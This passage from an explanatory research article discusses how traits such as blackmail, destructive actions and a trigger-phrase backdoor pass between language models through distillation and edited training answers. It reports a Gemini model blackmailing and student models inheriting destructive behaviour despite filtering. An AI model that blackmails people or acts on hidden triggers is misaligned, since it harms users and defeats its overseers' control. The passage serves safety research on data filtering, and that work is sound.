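Removing the prompts left the model without examples of how to answer them, so it apparently generalized from Gemini's other answers. Replacing the answers gave it examples of different behavior. Engels and Nanda think Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to roleplay. Blackmail was also easier to bring back than date confusion. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts involving refusals, under 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

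The researchers count these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. They also doubt that a single "Gemini" persona explains all of the results, since the three traits behaved so differently. They have not identified which features of the answers carry the traits.

Filtering has failed in other settings too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers added a model to check for destructive actions that a keyword filter had missed. The model removed one of 1,200 records, and the student models became no less destructive. However, one trait, a tendency to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, did not pass to students at all.

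### What this implies for each kind of example

Experiments have shown that traits carry over through new answers written by another model and through rewrites. For edited answers, this is only inferred. The training updates from a model's own unedited text mostly cancel out, so edits probably leave the model's existing traits in place unless they target those traits. An editor who removed only the threat from a blackmail transcript might leave in the roleplay that led to it. The Gemini results suggest replacing the whole answer in such cases, but nobody has compared that with a small edit.

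Edited answers may pose a greater risk when developers collect them from a finished assistant and use them to train a fresh copy of its base model. The answers would still be mostly the assistant's text, and the two models would share the same starting weights, the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest. The fresh copy could pick up traits that the edits did not change.

The editor's own traits could also enter the training data, even through a few words, since Tang and Yen's experiments show that a small share of tokens can matter. To test this directly, researchers could have Tang and Yen's two teachers edit a third model's answers, then check whether students trained on the two edited sets differ. Until someone runs that test, it is sensible to test the editor or teacher itself for unwanted behaviour, as Gisler and colleagues suggest for any model that generates training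 data.

Human writers pass on visible habits, as the DITTO experiments showed. It is unknown whether they also pass on traits that readers can't see. The theorem about shared weights gives no reason to expect this, since a person shares no weights with the model. But a writer's answers could still contain faint clues to an opinion, spread over many examples, and a model might learn from those clues as it does from the ones in a teacher model's answers.
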